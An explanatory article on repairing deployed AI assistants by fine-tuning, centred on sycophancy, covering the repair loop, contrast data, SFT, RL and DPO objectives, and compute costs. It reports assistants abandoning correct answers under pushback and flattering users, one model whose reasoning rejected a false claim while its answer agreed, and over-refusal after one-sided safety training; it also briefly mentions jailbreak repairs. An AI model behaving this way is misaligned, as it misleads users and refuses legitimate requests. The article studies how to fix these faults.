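# Repairing deployed AI assistants by repeated fine-tuning, its cost and its limits

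## What does it mean to repair a model by fine-tuning?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text piece by piece using billions of stored numbers called weights. Training sets these weights and can continue after the assistant's release. If users or testers find a specific fault, the developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the right behaviour, and then replace the old version with the new one. Developers do this routinely, but how much it can achieve is less settled.

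One fault an assistant can have is giving up a correct answer when a user objects. For example, a user asks how many days February had in 2024, and the assistant correctly answers 29. The user says it was 28, without giving a reason, and the assistant apologises and agrees. Researchers treat this as a kind of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear.

Changing an answer under pushback is a common fault. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the question "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, and that users' false counter-claims reversed 13 to 27.5% of correct judgments. Two small models did worse in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). Under pushback, they dropped a correct answer about 42% and 43% of the time, but moved from a wrong answer to the right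 one in only 12.5% and 14% of cases. Some gap is to be expected, since a model that got a question wrong may not have the right answer available, but pushback was evidently a poor way to get either model to check its work.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of changed answer. In "unsupported yielding", the model is right when the question is asked on its own but switches to a wrong answer after the user pushes back with no new information. In "rational updating", the model is wrong when the question is asked on its own but switches to the right answer after the user supplies relevant evidence. A developer wants to reduce unsupported yielding and keep rational updating, so training the assistant never to change an answer would be the wrong repair.

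The newest models still differ widely in how they respond to pressure from users. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. On arithmetic, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working. On moral questions, they measured how far verdicts moved, not whether they were correct. How readily a model followed a user with the opposite opinion barely predicted how readily it backed down when a user merely disputed its answer. GPT-5 mini's verdicts shifted by 38 percentage points when the user gave an opposing opinion, but by only about 5 after a mild challenge. "Giving in to users" therefore covers more than one behaviour, and a developer who wants to remove the fault must first decide which behaviour to remove.

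### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The result, called a base model, has broad knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. For example, according to CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, the base version of GPT-3 might continue a question about the capital of France with "(2 points)", as if the question were from an exam paper.

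Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects example conversations with good answers, written by people or existing models, and trains the model to reproduce those answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different data.

In preference training, a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same question. The developer trains the model directly on these pairs or uses them to build a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so preference data is cheaper to collect.

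In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from a reward model, an automatic check on whether a sum is right, or users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines preference training with RL by using a reward model trained on human comparisons of answers.

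The habit of giving in seems to come partly from these later stages. *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy grows with model size and with RLHF, and that Sharma and colleagues traced it in part to human raters who rewarded agreement. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy. Post-training can therefore either strengthen or weaken the fault in the February example.

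Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a much smaller, chosen set of data, and developers can do it with SFT, preference training or RL. A repair is fine-tuning aimed at one identified fault. It starts from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights, and produces a new checkpoint. The developer keeps the old one in case it is needed again. People also use "fine-tuning" for a full post-training run, which takes a base model through all the later stages from the beginning and is a larger job than a repair.

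### The repair loop

Repairs come in rounds. The developer monitors the released assistant through complaints, ratings and tests, and collects conversations that show the fault. For each one, a person or another model writes the answer the assistant should have given. In the February case, this would be a polite reply that repeats the correct answer of 29 days and mentions the leap year. The developer trains on these corrected conversations, tests the new checkpoint, releases it if the results are good, and then starts monitoring again.

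The tests have to show that the fault has shrunk and catch any regressions, meaning behaviours or abilities that were sound before the update and are worse after it. CSET describes an apparent case from late 2023, when ChatGPT became more likely to refuse long tasks after an update. A later update seems to have fixed the problem.

Much of this picture's popularity comes from Andrej Karpathy's talk *Intro to Large Language Models* (2023), whose recording has about 3.9 million views. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, contrasted rare, expensive pretraining with frequent, cheap fine-tuning. He estimated that companies pretrain perhaps once a year or once every several months. Fine-tuning might use 100,000 example conversations and take about a day, so a company could repeat it every week or even every day. To fix a misbehaviour, a person replaces the wrong response with the right one, and the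 corrected conversation goes into the training data for the next round.

Those figures were rough and date from late 2023. Large updates to one OpenAI product came less often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then the standard ChatGPT model, in the year after its launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. The count covers only major changes to personality and helpfulness, so smaller adjustments may have come more often.

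The updates also took more work than the word "repair" suggests. OpenAI says each one involved new post-training that started from a pretrained base model, with SFT on a broad set of ideal responses and then RL with many reward signals. Staff often tested many minor adjustments separately and then combined them in a single updated model. Karpathy describes a similar process, in which the corrected conversation goes into a large training set and takes effect when the company next runs the whole fine-tuning stage.

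A developer could repair the February fault by adding corrected conversations to the full post-training data and running all of post-training again. It could also take the released checkpoint and train it briefly on the corrected conversations, perhaps with some general examples mixed in. The full run costs far more, but it lets the developer rebalance the whole mixture of data and rewards. The short run is quick and adds each repair to a model that already contains the previous ones. People who argue that repairs are cheap tend to mean the short run, but the best-known improvements in commercial assistants may owe more to full runs.

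### Prompts, filters and rollbacks

Developers have quicker ways to respond to a fault than training. In *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*, the law professor Paul Ohm (2024) compares four ways of shaping a generative model: pretraining, fine-tuning (by which he means all training after the base model), in-context learning (which works through the text of the prompt), and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. He does not include rolling back to an older checkpoint, which is often the obvious response to a bad update.

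| Response | Speed | Persistence | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Until someone removes the text | Unchanged |
| Filter inputs or outputs | Quick for a word list, slower for a trained detector | As long as the filter stands between user and model | Unchanged |
| Return to an older checkpoint | About a day for GPT-4o | Until the next update | Replaced with an earlier set |
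| Repair by fine-tuning | Days or more, including data and tests | In every copy of the new checkpoint | Changed |

A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation. An ordinary prompt affects a single session, but as Ohm notes, a system prompt reaches every user, which makes it almost part of the product's code.

OpenAI used both a prompt change and a rollback in April 2025, after a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

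The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison of the two prompts. The earlier one had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, and an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, at first blamed the system message for the behaviour. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI mainly blamed training. It said that several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company said the new prompt had quickly removed much of the harm, but did not treat it as a complete fix. The rollback also removed the update's attempted improvements in memory and fresher data. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, had already listed changes to the company's core training techniques among its next steps.

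An instruction in the prompt can suppress a habit without removing it from the model's weights. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had favoured answers with creatures in them. The company removed that signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so staff added an instruction against the habit to the prompt for Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction also forbids mention of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back, which is useful only because the habit is still in the weights.

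Filters have the same weakness, because anyone who takes the model out of the surrounding software removes the filter too, and the model then behaves as it did before. But a filter that blocks a particular person's name can be very dependable, which Ohm counts in its favour, though nicknames and descriptions get through.

None of these methods does much to fix the February fault. An output filter would need a way to determine that 29 was the right answer. A rollback needs an older checkpoint without the fault, and sycophancy is so widespread among assistants that the developer may not have one. An instruction to keep correct answers under pressure is worth trying because it takes very little effort, but the model would have to follow it using the same weights that produced the fault. That leaves training, which for most developers means fine-tuning, because nobody repeats a pretraining run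 to correct one habit. Ohm argues more generally that fine-tuning will often offer the best balance of power, precision and disruption.

### Two claims about repair

People who describe pretraining as rare and fine-tuning as frequent tend to accept two claims together. One is that a repair is cheap. Ohm estimates that fine-tuning costs anywhere from dollars to millions, a range that covers both a small correction and the making of a whole assistant. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on which of these someone means and which costs they count besides computing.

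The other claim is that repeatedly finding and correcting faults eventually produces a good model, with few faults left. Karpathy told his audience only that the model will improve "in that situation" after a correction. For repairs to add up to a good model, the improvement must also extend to conversations that nobody collected, and the training must not damage the rest of the model's behaviour.

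## How is one round of repair carried out?

A round of repair begins when someone notices a fault, such as the assistant correctly answering that February 2024 had 29 days, then backing down because a user objected. One bad conversation is not enough to train on, so the developer first has to find out how widespread the fault is, decide what the assistant should have done, build examples and choose a training method. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a similar sequence for a more serious fault, poor answers to people in mental distress. Staff defined the problem, measured it, checked their definitions with outside experts, post-trained the model and changed the product around it, and then measured the problem again.

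### Finding the fault and its extent

A developer can look for a fault in real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a search for a fault closely related to the one in February. The company randomly sampled 1 million conversations with its assistant Claude and had about 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier then checked whether Claude had been sycophantic, for example by dropping a position when challenged or overpraising an idea.

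The classifier flagged 9% of the guidance conversations, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic worked on relationship conversations because they were common enough to contain the largest number of sycophantic answers. Staff then looked for triggers of sycophancy. People pushed back more often in relationship conversations than elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic 18% of the time when they did and 9% when they did not. Some users criticised Claude's first assessment, while others supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Such patterns are more useful for a repair than the overall rate, because the developer can write new training conversations around them.

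Sampling works less well when the fault is rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless messages would produce about ten false alarms for every real case. The company therefore also tests its models on conversations where they are especially likely to fail. The failure rate on such a test doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter the fault, but it makes differences between two checkpoints easier to see.

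Developers can also find faults by testing, before users encounter them. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for categories of ordinary queries that lead a model to break its written character specification. A developer can generate many different training examples from a category, which is hard to do from a single strange prompt.

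### Defining the right behaviour

For the February fault, the aim is to make the assistant give in less often without good reason, while still changing its answer when there is good reason to. Because the question is about the calendar, anyone can check whether a change of answer was justified.

For many faults, there is no set of correct answers to check responses against. For its work on responses to users in distress, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour, and more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed 71 to 77% of the time, so a repair based on such ratings will depend partly on which raters the developer chose.

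The definition also has to specify which part of the model's output counts. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) gives an example in which the user claims that prenatal vitamins cause birth defects. Before the repair, the small model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but its final answer still went along with the user. A grader that looked only at the reasoning would have passed this response.

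### Building the examples

The model being repaired can supply the corrected replies itself. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs a plain question with a version in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. The model answers the plain question and is then trained to give that answer to the second version. In the February case, the developer would ask the question without any objection, get "29", and train the model to give the same answer after the user objects.

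Using the model's own fresh answers avoids two problems that the paper identifies in older datasets. Answers from an earlier model may be weaker than what the current model can produce, and they may follow standards that the developer has since changed. But the model must answer the plain question correctly. The early repair in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), by Wei and colleagues, worked best after the researchers removed prompts with claims that the model could not judge. Training on such prompts gives the model practice at contradicting users about things it does not know.

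Training a model on its own answers is now common. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise repairs for ten faults. Of the methods proposed for sycophancy, 98% used the target model's own non-sycophantic answers, but the rules forbade the agents to copy answers from a stronger model, which made this choice more likely.

The dataset can be small. In one comparison, *MONICA* (2025) used 2,000 pairs of answers for a preference repair for sycophancy, keeping 5% of them for validation.

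### Why the data need contrast cases

If every training conversation contains a mistaken objection, the model can fit the data perfectly by rejecting all objections, without learning to tell which ones are correct. Contrast cases, which look like the failures except that the user is right to object, remove this shortcut. For example, the assistant says that February 2024 had 28 days, the user points out that it was a leap year, and the example reply accepts the correction.

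Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, measured what happens without them. They took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added a user's hesitant suggestion of the right answer. Three models fine-tuned on data that taught them to disagree with false claims accepted the correction only 27 to 47% of the time. When prompted to think step by step instead of fine-tuned, the same three models accepted it 61 to 75% of the time, but the prompt did little or nothing to stop them giving in to wrong objections.

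Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) make a more direct comparison in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models debate trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn, and scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to. This produced some pairs in which the better reply resisted persuasion and others in which it accepted it. They then trained a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, on one kind of pair or on an equal mixture of both.

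Training only on resistance cut accuracy from 61.5% to 13.7% in cases where the model should have accepted a correction. It also did not reliably improve accuracy in this model in cases where it should have resisted. Accuracy in those cases was 54.5% before training and averaged 50.7% afterward, with large differences between training runs. Training on the balanced data raised accuracy to 68.7% where the model should have accepted a correction and to 80.4% where it should have resisted.

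A test that measured only the drop in accuracy could have hidden this. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked models whether they were sure, the original model's accuracy fell by 33 percentage points and the resistance-only model's fell by 0.4. The resistance-only model's accuracy fell less because it had fewer correct answers to abandon. It started at 44% accuracy, compared with 73% for the original, partly because some training runs had produced a model that refused to answer questions.

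The researchers also looked at how a smaller model with balanced training decided whether to change its answer. It tended to switch when it assigned a high probability to the proposed answer and a low one to its own. These two probabilities alone predicted about 96% of its decisions. The contrast cases apparently led the model to compare the two answers, as a developer would want. The comparison can be no better than the model's knowledge of the subject.

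### Three training objectives

The developer next chooses what training should optimise. In the formulas below, $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a reply, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that reply.

SFT minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the examples. The loss is large when the model gives the example reply a low probability, so lowering the loss makes that reply more likely. Because the model writes one token at a time, the loss for a reply is the sum of the losses for its tokens. If the model gives the token "29" a probability of 0.1 where it appears in the example reply, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss. At 0.9, it adds about 0.1. The formula contains no bad replies, so a bad reply such as "You're right,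 it was 28" becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one.

In RL, the reward $r(x,y)$ is the score for a reply. The usual objective, which training tries to maximise, has a second term:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the new model has drifted from the reference model. It is the average, over replies sampled from the new model, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the reply is under the new model than under the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts against the reward.

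*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it learned from, so an assistant whose replies drift too far from these may get high scores for bad ones. The penalty also keeps the assistant's replies varied and stops it from settling on a single high-scoring one.

The same paper gives a formula for the best solution to this objective. It multiplies each reply's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting model keeps the answer 29 20% of the time and gives in otherwise, and the reward is 1 for keeping it and 0 for giving in. With $\beta=1$, the best solution keeps the answer about 40% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. A small $\beta$ therefore allows a strong repair, but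 it also lets a mistake in the reward change the model just as strongly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works towards the same objective without a separate reward model or an RL loop. In each pair, $y_w$ is the better reply and $y_l$ the worse one. Let $g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive if a reply has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely. DPO then minimises:

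$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_w)-g(y_l))\big)\right]$$

The function $\sigma$ turns $\beta$ times the difference between the two values of $g$ into the probability of the preference under the model. Before training changes the model, this probability is one half. The loss falls as $g$ for the better reply rises relative to $g$ for the worse one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference model, which enters through $g$, replaces the explicit KL penalty.

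DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate. The loss formula depends only on the gap between the two replies, so the loss can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the worse one drops more. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran SFT on the better replies first and then applied DPO to the pairs.

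There is some evidence that RL repairs false agreement better than SFT. Beigi and colleagues trained three models of about 7 billion weights on the same collection of worked reasoning, once with each method. When users challenged correct answers, the original models scored 12 to 18% on the researchers' truthfulness measure. SFT raised this to 32 to 39% and RL to 50 to 60%. However, the RL method was the researchers' own, and it used a score for every step of reasoning, which SFT ignored. SFT is simpler to run and needs no scoring system during training, which may matter more for a small repair.

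### Testing and deciding on release

The developer should now test the new checkpoint on held-out cases, which are cases not used in training or in choosing the repair. These should include both mistaken and justified objections, and other tests should cover the model's general abilities.

Anthropic deliberately made its test hard. Staff took real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, then had the new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so it is harder for the model to stop being sycophantic partway through than to avoid sycophancy in a new conversation.

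Different tests can give very different figures for the same repair, and all of them can be correct, so no single figure shows how well the repair worked. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired replies in real traffic by 65%. On the company's hard automated test, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%, so undesired replies fell by almost 90%. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

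Tests of general ability are often too small to detect modest damage. Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that clearly lowered a model's score on three tests of 200 to 300 questions each. With so few questions, a score had to drop by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before the check could reliably detect it. They acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that the model's abilities are unchanged.

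Even with good measurements, the developer has to decide which checkpoint to release, if any. One may give in to mistaken users less often, while another rejects fewer valid corrections, so the developer has to judge which error matters more for the product. The developer also has to judge whether either checkpoint is better than the version people are already using. OpenAI staff combine many separately tested adjustments into one update, so they make this decision for the update as a whole.

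### A3, an automated round

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out most of a round of repair with little human help. The system shows how the steps fit together, because the researchers had to specify each one. They tried it on sycophancy, political bias and a kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) that nests several tricks inside one another.

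The system starts with one example of a model behaving badly. The model's description of what went wrong provides a first hypothesis about which queries trigger the fault. An agent then proposes further hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an existing one. For the February fault, one hypothesis might be that the model gives in on calendar facts, and the next that it gives in on historical dates.

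The agent ran for ten iterations and proposed five to six hypotheses on average in each. For every hypothesis, it produced 20 "harmful" queries designed to trigger the fault and 20 "benign" counterparts for contrast, or roughly 1,000 to 1,200 queries of each kind in total. In the sycophancy data, the harmful queries were mainly conversations in which a user rejects a correct answer, while in the benign ones the assistant's earlier answer was wrong. Before each new proposal, the agent saw how often the model had failed on earlier hypotheses and how often it had been too defensive on benign queries, so it could explore the areas where the fault was worst.

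Another agent split the material into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for a final test. The training and validation queries came from the same hypotheses. The test queries came from clearly different hypotheses, so they were out of distribution, meaning unlike the cases the model had trained on.

Zhang and colleagues used SFT with two safeguards. The first was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The second was replay data, general training examples mixed into a repair so that the model keeps its other abilities. Each model produced its own replay data before the repair by answering queries from a general post-training dataset, so this part of the training taught it to continue answering ordinary questions as it already did.

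The best settings depend on the model and the fault, so an agent searched for them over 30 iterations. It used the results of earlier attempts to adjust the learning rate, the size of the LoRA matrices, the number of passes through the data, the share of replay data and the weight of each hypothesis. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. The aim was a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability, and as few overly defensive answers to benign queries as possible.

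On Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, a small open model, the repair came close to these targets. In the out-of-distribution test for sycophancy, the model failed on 5.3% of harmful queries and was too defensive on 1.1% of benign ones. With 20 well-chosen examples in the prompt and no training, the failure rate was still 35%.

The result was less favorable on an outside sycophancy test by Sharma and colleagues, where the rate of sycophancy fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the repaired model clearly still had much of the fault. The score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell only slightly, from 52.9% to 52.4%. Each MMLU-Pro score had a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the test was too imprecise to confirm that the loss was under 1%.

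Zhang and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on the older synthetic data from Wei and colleagues. This made sycophancy worse on A3's own tests and on an outside one. The settings had been tuned for A3's data, which put the older data at a disadvantage. Still, a dataset shouldn't be assumed to help just because it is labelled as anti-sycophancy training.

The second model, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, was much harder to repair. It was prone to catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. To prevent this, the agent gave 85% of the training budget to replay data and 15% to correcting the fault. Sycophancy fell, but the reported improvements were small, just over 2% in the failure rate and 6% in the rate of overly defensive answers.

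The researchers had also planned a simpler comparison, with 15% replay data, 85% repair data and fixed settings chosen by hand for Qwen. These settings suited Qwen, but on Llama, which is almost the same size, they cut the MMLU-Pro score from 46% to 12%. Most questions in that test have ten options, so 12% is little better than guessing.

After this experience, Zhang and colleagues advise developers to add safety data to the general post-training corpus instead of further training a finished assistant. They did not test this alternative.

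### Continuing a checkpoint or rerunning post-training

Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared the two starting points in *Merge to Learn*, though for adding skills and not for removing a fault. They began with an assistant made by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on about 275,000 general examples. To improve its understanding of scientific papers, they tried both training the assistant further on science examples and going back to the pretrained model to train it on the general and science examples together. In a third method, they trained the pretrained model on the science examples alone, calculated how its weights had changed, and added a fraction of that change to the assistant's weights.

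| Method | General skills | Science | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 49.9 | 27.9 | – |
| Continue from the assistant | 33.7 | 40.6 | 1,005 |
| Retrain on all the data | 50.6 | 37.8 | 11,766 |
| Train separately and merge | 47.1 | 38.2 | 479 |

Including the trial runs needed to find a good mixture, retraining took almost twelve times as many steps as continued training, but it kept the assistant's general skills, while continued training lost about a third of them. The comparison puts continued training at a disadvantage, because Morrison and colleagues used no replay data and up to 61,000 new examples, far more than A3 used. It also understates how much training a commercial rerun would take, since their retraining was a single SFT stage, without the preference training and RL that large developers add.

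Retraining did not make up for one-sided data. In another experiment, Morrison and colleagues added science, coding and safety examples together, and every safety example was a dangerous request paired with a refusal. The original assistant scored 99.2 out of 100 on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Over-refusal lowered the score to 16.0 after continued training, and it was still only 37.2 after retraining on everything. Merging kept the score at 93.2, but the merged model was weaker on the safety tests than the other two. A developer who reruns post-training therefore still needs contrast cases.

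Continuing from the released checkpoint is cheaper than rerunning the original training, and anyone with the model's weights can do it. A rerun requires the original training data, which the makers of many open models do not publish. Continuing also makes the effect of a repair easier to see. If two checkpoints differ only by training on the repair data and the chosen replay data, a change in behaviour almost certainly comes from that training. However, the new training may overwrite something the developer did not think to protect, and the next repair then starts from the damaged model.

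Rerunning the fine-tuning lets the model learn the new behaviour alongside everything else. But every other behaviour may also change, so the developer has to retest the whole assistant. It also becomes difficult to tell what effect any one group of examples had.

To make Claude less sycophantic in relationship guidance, Anthropic wrote synthetic conversations based on the patterns of pushback it had found. It had Claude produce two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic included these examples in the training of two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other kinds of guidance too. Because so much else had changed between the models, Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new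 examples.

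## How much computing does a repair take compared with pretraining?

Pretraining a large model takes millions of chip-hours, while a short repair may take fewer than ten. A rough formula is enough to show a gap this wide. Several developers have also published how much computing their full post-training runs used.

### The cost of training on one token

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave an estimate that is still in common use:

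$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the total number of FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters (another word for weights), and $D$ is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats.

The 6 comes from two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model reads the text and predicts each next token. Every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change the weights to improve the prediction. *CWM* (2025) explains that this takes about twice as much computing because the software has to calculate how the error depends on both the weights and the inputs of each layer. The backward pass therefore adds another 4 FLOP per weight.

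The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computing per token as the text gets longer. CWM's figure for this extra computing per token is $6SdL$, where $S$ is the length in tokens, $d$ is the width of the model and $L$ is its number of layers. A model with 70 billion parameters might have 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Attention would then add about 1% to the computing needed to train on conversations of 1,000 tokens, but would more than double it at 131,000 tokens. The formula is therefore adequate for the February fault, but its estimate would be much too low for a fault that appears only in very long conversations.

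A repair doesn't change the number of parameters, $N$, so $N$ cancels in the ratio of the repair's compute to the model's pretraining compute, which is roughly the ratio of their token counts. The same holds for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, as long as $N$ counts only the weights in use.

### A hypothetical repair

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives $6 \times 70\text{ billion} \times 15\text{ trillion}$, or $6.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP. The developer later repairs the February fault by training the model three times on 10,000 corrected conversations of 1,000 tokens each. The repair processes 30 million tokens and takes $1.26\times10^{19}$ FLOP, which is 1/500,000 of the pretraining compute.

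If each chip performs 400 trillion FLOP a second, pretraining takes about 4.4 million chip-hours and the repair takes about 9. A machine with eight chips would finish the repair in a little over an hour but would need about 62 years for the pretraining, if its memory could hold the model.

The assumed speed of 400 trillion FLOP a second per chip is realistic for small models but optimistic for one of this size. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measured 382 to 415 trillion on models of up to 3 billion parameters. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the main training stages of a 70-billion-parameter model ran at 195 to 325 trillion. Its predecessor, *Apertus* (2025), describes a training run close to the example. It estimates that pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens took $6.74\times10^{24}$ FLOP and around 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures and downtime. The formula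 therefore underestimated the FLOP by 7%, and the assumed speed made the estimate of chip time about a quarter too low.

The 9 hours for the repair are probably a little low too. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data* (2023) lists an SFT run of almost the same size, $1.1\times10^{19}$ FLOP on a model with 33 billion parameters, which took 37.4 hours of chip time. The run used older chips with about a third of the peak speed of those in the example, which would need around 12 hours.

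A careful repair also needs more training than the example assumes. With 85% replay data, the share A3 used for its Llama model, 30 million tokens of repair data would become 200 million tokens in total, and training would take about 58 chip-hours. If the developer also tried 30 settings, as A3's agent did, with a full-length run for each, the total would reach 1,750 chip-hours, or one part in 2,500 of the pretraining. Padding can add more, because developers often fill short conversations with blank tokens up to a fixed length, and the chips process those too. Even so, a repair of this kind is unlikely to use as much as 1% of the computing used in pretraining.

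The amount of pretraining matters more to the ratio than the size of the model. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Italian model pretrained on 2.5 trillion tokens and compares it with Llama 3, at 15 trillion, and Qwen3, at 36 trillion. The same 30-million-token repair would be one part in about 83,000 of the Italian model's pretraining tokens and one part in 1.2 million of Qwen3's.

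### If the repair uses RL

An RL repair takes more compute per token because the model has to write the answers it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about $10N$ FLOP per token: $2N$ for the forward pass that writes the answer, $2N$ for a forward pass through the reference model that the developer uses to measure drift, and the usual $6N$ for training on the answer.

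Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model has it write eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, at 1,000 tokens per answer, and does this five times. The model produces 400 million tokens, and the repair takes $2.8\times10^{20}$ FLOP. That is 22 times as much as the SFT repair, but only 1/22,500 of the pretraining compute. Scoring the answers takes almost no extra compute if a simple program can check for the answer "29". A reward model as large as the assistant would add another $2N$ FLOP per token.

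At 400 trillion FLOP a second, this would take a little over 190 chip-hours, but chips are much slower at writing text than at training. During training, a chip can load a weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, so the chip must reload the weights for each token, and memory speed limits how fast it can write. Writing many answers at once only partly solves this. According to *SortedRL* (2026), generating answers can use 70% of the computing resources in RL when answers are 16,000 tokens long. At that share, the hypothetical RL repair would need about 520 chip-hours.

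### What whole post-training runs have cost

The InstructGPT models were early assistants that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports the computing used to train them in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion FLOP per second for a day, or $8.64\times10^{19}$ FLOP. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RL took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The hypothetical SFT repair would take about 0.15.

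The number of examples is a poor guide to how much computing a fine-tuning run takes. OpenAI's SFT stage used only about 13,000 prompts, close to the 10,000 conversations in the example. But by the formula, 4.9 petaflop/s-days on a model with 175 billion parameters correspond to about 400 million tokens, or some 31,000 per prompt. The model must have gone through the examples many times, or the examples must have been long or heavily padded.

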